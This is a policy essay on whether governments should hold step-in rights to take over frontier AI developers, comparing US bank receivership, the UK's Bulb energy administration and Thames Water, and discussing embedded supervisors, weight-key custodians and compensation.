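When an official suspends a licence or issues an emergency order, the developer's staff still have to carry it out, and its managers still make every decision the order leaves open. A step-in right ends that dependence by temporarily putting someone else in charge. It transfers the owner's residual control right, whereas an emergency order takes away only a single decision.

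Taking over a company could help if the developer defied an order or lost control of its own systems. It could also help if switching a model off would be dangerous, for example because hospitals relied on it. Somebody would then have to keep the model running safely while engineers looked for the fault.

The AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU do not include step-in rights, and neither do the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, Anthropic's draft or ARI's blueprint. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill only asks officials to consider nationalization. Legislators have much more experience with banks and utilities, which can also harm outsiders when they fail.

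### Falling capital at an American bank

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts. The federal banking code (govinfo, *Title 12—Banks and Banking*) requires regulators to sort insured banks by their capital and intervene more forcefully as it falls. The aim is to limit losses to the fund that repays depositors.

| Category | What follows |
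|---|---|
| Well or adequately capitalized | The bank may not pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized |
| Undercapitalized | It must produce a recovery plan, normally within 45 days, and needs approval to grow or enter new businesses |
| Significantly undercapitalized | The regulator must do more, such as making it sell shares, end a risky activity or dismiss executives |
| Critically undercapitalized | Within 90 days the regulator must appoint a receiver or conservator, or explain in writing why something else would work better |

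Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion and capital of $8 billion, and then loses $6.5 billion. It has $1.5 billion of capital left against assets of $93.5 billion, or 1.6%. Regulators may not set the critical level below 2%, so this bank has fallen below it. The rule applies whether the loss came from bad mortgages or from a kind of trading that did not exist when Congress passed the rule in 1991.

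The rule also makes it hard for regulators to wait. A decision to try something other than a takeover lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one. If the bank is still critically short of capital about a year after it first became so, the regulator must appoint a receiver, with a narrow exception for banks that are clearly recovering. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Commerce Secretary must consider an order when a verifier reports an imminent catastrophe, but does not have to issue one.

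Supervisors do hesitate to use their strongest powers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who has the authority to stop frontier AI, gives the example of Credit Suisse. The Swiss regulator had worried about the bank for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Regulators can also step in when a bank has enough capital, because it can run out of cash while its accounts still look healthy. Another part of *Title 12—Banks and Banking* lets them appoint a receiver if a bank probably cannot meet withdrawals, wilfully violates a final order to stop a practice, hides its records or refuses an inspection.

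The receiver is usually the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also runs the deposit fund. It acquires all the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers, and can run the bank, merge it with another or transfer its assets without the owners' consent. Under the statute on OpenJurist, the regulator can appoint a receiver for a national bank without notice or a hearing, and the bank then has 30 days to ask a federal court to reverse the decision. The largest banks must also write plans in advance, known as living wills, for winding them up in an orderly way.

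### A British court takes over Bulb

In Britain, a court appoints the person who takes over a failing energy supplier. The *Energy Act 2011* requires this administrator to keep energy flowing at the lowest reasonable cost until someone rescues the company or takes over its business. An ordinary administrator works mainly for the creditors and might have no reason to keep supplying customers. Under the *Energy Act 2004*, only a minister, or the regulator Ofgem with a minister's consent, can ask the court to make the appointment, usually on the ground that the company cannot pay its debts or probably will not be able to.

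Officials first used this power for Bulb, a supplier with 1.5 million customers, on 24 November 2021. Energy prices had risen sharply, and 29 suppliers failed in under a year. Ofgem normally moves a failed supplier's customers to a competitor, but officials thought Bulb was too large for that. The High Court appointed three administrators from Teneo, an advisory firm.

The government had prepared for such a failure. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023), officials had tested several scenarios between 2018 and 2020 and written a handbook with draft court applications and a model funding agreement. But the handbook did not cover how an administrator should buy energy. Before Teneo took over, the government decided that Teneo should buy at each day's price instead of fixing prices in advance. Ofgem advised fixing at least some prices. Prices later fell,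 and the decision saved an estimated £240.7 million but could have cost the taxpayer a similar amount.

As officers of the court, the administrators answered to it rather than to the government. But they could not run Bulb without public money, which gave the government authority over the most expensive decisions. The court approved a £1.69 billion funding agreement that departed from the usual order for repaying creditors, as the law firm Walker Morris (2022) explained.

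Finding a buyer took ten months. Advisers approached 77 companies and investors, but only Octopus Energy made a final bid. Rival suppliers asked the court to examine the merits of the transfer, but the court held that its role was limited, according to Mills & Reeve's *Court sets effective time for energy transfer*. Octopus took over Bulb's customers on 20 December 2022, almost 13 months after the takeover began.

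By January 2023 advisers' fees had reached £52.7 million, and the National Audit Office put total public funding at £3.02 billion before repayments. Octopus Energy's *UK Government reaps £1.5bn profit from Octopus-Bulb deal, closing the bailout chapter* (2024) announced that the company had repaid more than £3 billion. The "profit" in the title mostly covered other costs of the rescue. The Independent's *Octopus Energy to repay £3bn of taxpayer money used for Bulb takeover* put the government's gain on the deal at nearly £1.3 billion, which left about £6 million of its costs uncovered. In the end the government lost little on the takeover, but it had to risk billions first.

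| | American bank | British energy supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Capital below a set level, or another listed ground | Normally, inability to pay debts, now or soon |
| Holder | Usually the FDIC | An administrator appointed by the High Court |
| Permitted action | Anything the owners and managers could do, and forced transfers | Running the company to maintain supply, and transferring its business |
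| Review | A federal court, if the bank sues within 30 days of the takeover | The High Court, before the takeover and to a limited extent afterwards |
| End | When the FDIC has restored, sold or wound up the bank | When a rescue or transfer makes the order unnecessary |

### A company that can pay its debts

Thames Water, which serves 16 million people in and around London, illustrates the legal uncertainty of taking over a company for its conduct rather than its finances. British law allows a water company to be put into special administration for failing badly in its duties, as well as for insolvency. But the parliamentary EFRA Committee's *Reject Thames Water investors* (2026) concludes that the wording is too vague for ministers to rely on poor performance alone without risking a legal battle. The committee considers insolvency the only credible trigger and wants Parliament to set clearer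 thresholds. *Thames Water* (2026), by the campaign group Good Law Project, accuses the government of misstating the law on taking control of the company.

Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had favoured taking over Thames Water but reportedly shelved the plan over the summer. Eastern Eye's *Andy Burnham wanted to seize Thames Water* attributes this to the legal risk and a possible £2 billion bill. In late November Thames Water was still asking the High Court for more time to pay its debts, Parke reported in *Thames Water warns High Court it will ‘most likely’ plunge into administration*.

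A dangerous frontier developer would probably be harder to take over than Thames Water, because it might be highly profitable. Regulators get some warning from a bank's capital, since a bank that takes too much risk eventually loses its own money, but a developer's revenue can grow while it imposes enormous risks on other people.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that older safeguards dealt with slower activities within one country, and with risks that people could describe in advance and whose harm they could mostly undo. Bank capital rules are a partial exception, since they need not list the causes of a loss. This works only because every cause has the same measurable result, and there is no agreed common measure of danger for AI.

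The paper proposes that each developer publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. Comparing the two would show what the paper calls review debt, which is the questions about one model that are still unresolved when work on the next begins. Suppose a developer finishes a model every three months, and a team that checks one at a time needs four months for each. After two years, the team has finished checking five of the developer's eight models.

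A law could restrict developers as their backlog grows, for example by limiting the next training run, much as bank regulators respond to falling capital. But a growing backlog would be a poor reason for a takeover. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the figures as a warning rather than a threshold, because the length of a review is not a reliable guide to its quality. Developers could also reduce the backlog on paper by classing serious questions as minor.

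Two other grounds in American banking law would transfer more easily. If a developer disobeyed a lawful order to stop, or hid records from an examiner, a court could appoint someone to run it without knowing exactly what the model might do. A developer that cooperated would not meet either ground, but it would usually obey a stop order, so nobody would need to take it over. The exception is a developer that tries to obey but can't, which the law would have to cover separately.

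Such triggers would also answer Menon's complaint about financial emergency powers in *Clarity Before Crisis* (2026). The Federal Reserve may lend in "unusual and exigent" circumstances, which the law does not define. It used this power in 2008 to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG, and the government took 79.9% of the company. Menon wants Congress to define in advance when such powers apply, what they allow and how long they last, because courts cannot set those limits fast enough during a crisis.

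### Staff, weights and borders

Bulb's administrators could buy energy on an open market, but an administrator at a frontier developer would depend on a small number of researchers, who could resign and join a competitor. The administrator could pay staff to stay but could not force them to. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within days.

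If they did stay, the administrator might do little more than approve their proposals, leaving the old managers' team in charge in practice. Ofgem chose its insolvency advisers two years before Bulb failed, and an AI regulator could choose and train administrators in advance. It could also require each developer to keep a plan that states who holds the passwords, which services must continue and how to restrict a model safely. Some of this would overlap with preparing for a shutdown.

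Acquiring the legal right to a model's weights does not stop somebody else from running a copy. A receiver has more control over a bank's loans, because borrowers have to repay the receiver once it holds the legal right to them. An employee who expected a takeover could copy the weights the night before, which is a reason to appoint an administrator without notice, as American regulators can do with a national bank.

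National borders limit both the American and the British approach. If an energy supplier is incorporated outside Great Britain, the administrator controls only its business and property in Great Britain. Under a similar rule for AI, a British administrator of an American developer might control only an office and some rented servers. Officials would also have to act faster. The attack on Hugging Face lasted several days, so a law that allowed them 90 days to act would be of little use.

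### Monitors, custodians and special shares

*Who Can Say No?* proposes placing a supervisor inside each frontier developer rather than taking the company over. The supervisor would have an employee's access and the authority to stop training runs above a set size, releases above a set level of ability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox. All the developers would pay into a shared fund, so that none paid its own supervisor. Disagreements would go to a named executive, then the board, then an independent body that does not yet exist, with a deadline at each step.

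Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, who would have access but no power to stop anything. They suggest starting with a contract that would take effect once enough developers had signed. They concede that a developer could withdraw when facing a costly stop, so a law would eventually be needed.

A supervisor of this kind could make a later takeover more practical. After a year inside the company, the supervisor's team would know its systems far better than an insolvency firm would, and could advise an administrator or become one. But the team might also have grown too sympathetic to the people it supervised.

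A government that wanted to control the models without taking over the company could require the developer to give an independent custodian part of the key needed to decrypt the weights. The custodian could then prevent new copies from starting, but could not shut down copies that were already running. Because developers constantly load their models onto new computers, the custodian would have to approve most requests automatically.

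A government can also get partial control through a "golden share", which lets it veto other shareholders on matters such as a change of control, as Reuters' *Thames Water creditors propose 'golden share' to avoid nationalization* (2026) explains. A veto over a sale would not help an official who needed a model switched off. OpenAI's nonprofit holds stronger special shares, which let it appoint the company's directors. A government that held such shares, usable only after a specified event, would have something close to a step-in right, although new directors would still need managers and staff to carry out their decisions.

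### Who pays

The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The owners of a failed bank often have little to claim because its debts exceed its assets, but a frontier developer could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars on the day of a takeover. Even a temporary takeover could be expensive. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the government had seized a mine to prevent a wartime strike, and the Supreme Court made it pay the owner for losses during the months it held the mine.

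An agency that had to compensate the developer from its own budget would give much more weight to a model's benefits than the official in the invented example did, which could improve its decisions. But fear of a large bill can also prevent a justified takeover, as it may have done at Thames Water.

The government could recover the cost of a takeover through a levy on AI developers. The Energy Act 2011 lets it recover the cost of an energy supplier's administration through other suppliers' charges to their customers. A levy would protect taxpayers, but careful companies would pay for a reckless one. A developer that provoked a takeover by disobeying a lawful order would have a weaker claim to compensation, because the government could already have stopped the activity that earned the lost profits.

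### A government that controls the model

An official who stops a model gives up its benefits, but one who takes over the developer can use the model. This makes a step-in right more tempting to abuse than an emergency order. When the Pentagon wanted Claude without Anthropic's two limits, it had to negotiate, threaten and finally exclude the company. An administrator running Anthropic who answered to the president could have removed the limits.

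American courts have resisted such seizures when Congress has not approved them. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A step-in law for AI would provide that approval, so the law itself would need to limit the government's power to take over a company.

Supporters can reply that a few executives already control these models, without any public duty like that of Bulb's administrators. A court-appointed administrator with a narrow objective would be more accountable than those executives. Congress could limit the objective to making the systems safe and keeping essential services running. It could also forbid the administrator from training new models or giving the government special access. The appointment could end after 30 days unless a judge renewed it.

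Ending a takeover by selling the company could also concentrate control. When Octopus acquired Bulb's customers, the six largest suppliers' share of the household electricity market rose from 82.8% to 87.8%. Very few companies could afford to buy a frontier developer and run its models, and most of them are its competitors, so a sale might leave one fewer developer. Returning the company to its owners could put the same people back in charge. If the government kept the company, the temporary takeover would become a nationalization.

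A court-appointed administrator is not necessarily independent either, as Bulb's reliance on public money showed. An AI administrator would need secure funding from the start, perhaps from the levy. One who had to ask the White House for money every month would find it hard to refuse when officials asked to use the model.
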